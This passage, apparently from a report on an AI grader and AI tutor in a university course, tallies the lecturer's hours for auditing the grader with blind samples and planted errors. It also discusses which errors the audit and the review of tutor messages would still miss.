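| Prepare and review planted errors | 2 hours + 20 × 7.7 minutes | 4.6 |
| Handle free appeals | 12 × 15 minutes | 3.0 |
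| Read tutor messages | 300 × 2 minutes | 10.0 |
| Follow up learners' reports | 12 weeks × 20 minutes | 4.0 |
| Write and analyse tests without AI | 4 × 2.5 hours | 10.0 |
| **Total** | | **77.3** |

The lecturer reviews the proposed marks, and a colleague does the blind marking before students see any results. If the random sample contains three or more errors, they hold back the marks and re-mark the rest. This would happen about 2% of the time if the error rate were 1%, and about 95% of the time if it were 10%. The planted errors come from the previous year's scripts, and the lecturer knows that they exist but not where they are.

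Marking takes 53 of the 77 hours. Marking every script by hand and handling the same appeals would take 43, so the AI grader adds about ten hours of work for this course. Even if each review took only four minutes, the grader would save only about four hours. In a course ten times as large, the two blind samples could stay the same size and still take 14 hours, while the time saved by reviewing instead of marking would rise from about eight hours to 83. A small course might do better to mark by hand or share its audit with other courses that set similar work.

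The scheme would still miss some errors. If the 60 random scripts contain no mistakes, as many as nine of the 216 reviewed marks could still be wrong, and those students would find out only by appealing. A group of 12 students would have about six scripts in the random sample, far too few to show whether the grader marks them differently. If the lecturer, her colleague and the grader all give long reports too much credit, their marks will agree and the audit will not detect the error.

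The 300 tutoring messages are only about 1% of the term's total. A wrong explanation will probably go unnoticed if no test covers it. The lecturer also has no transcripts from students who ask a general chatbot at home. Some misunderstandings will appear only in the next year's course, where another lecturer will have little reason to connect them with the tutor.
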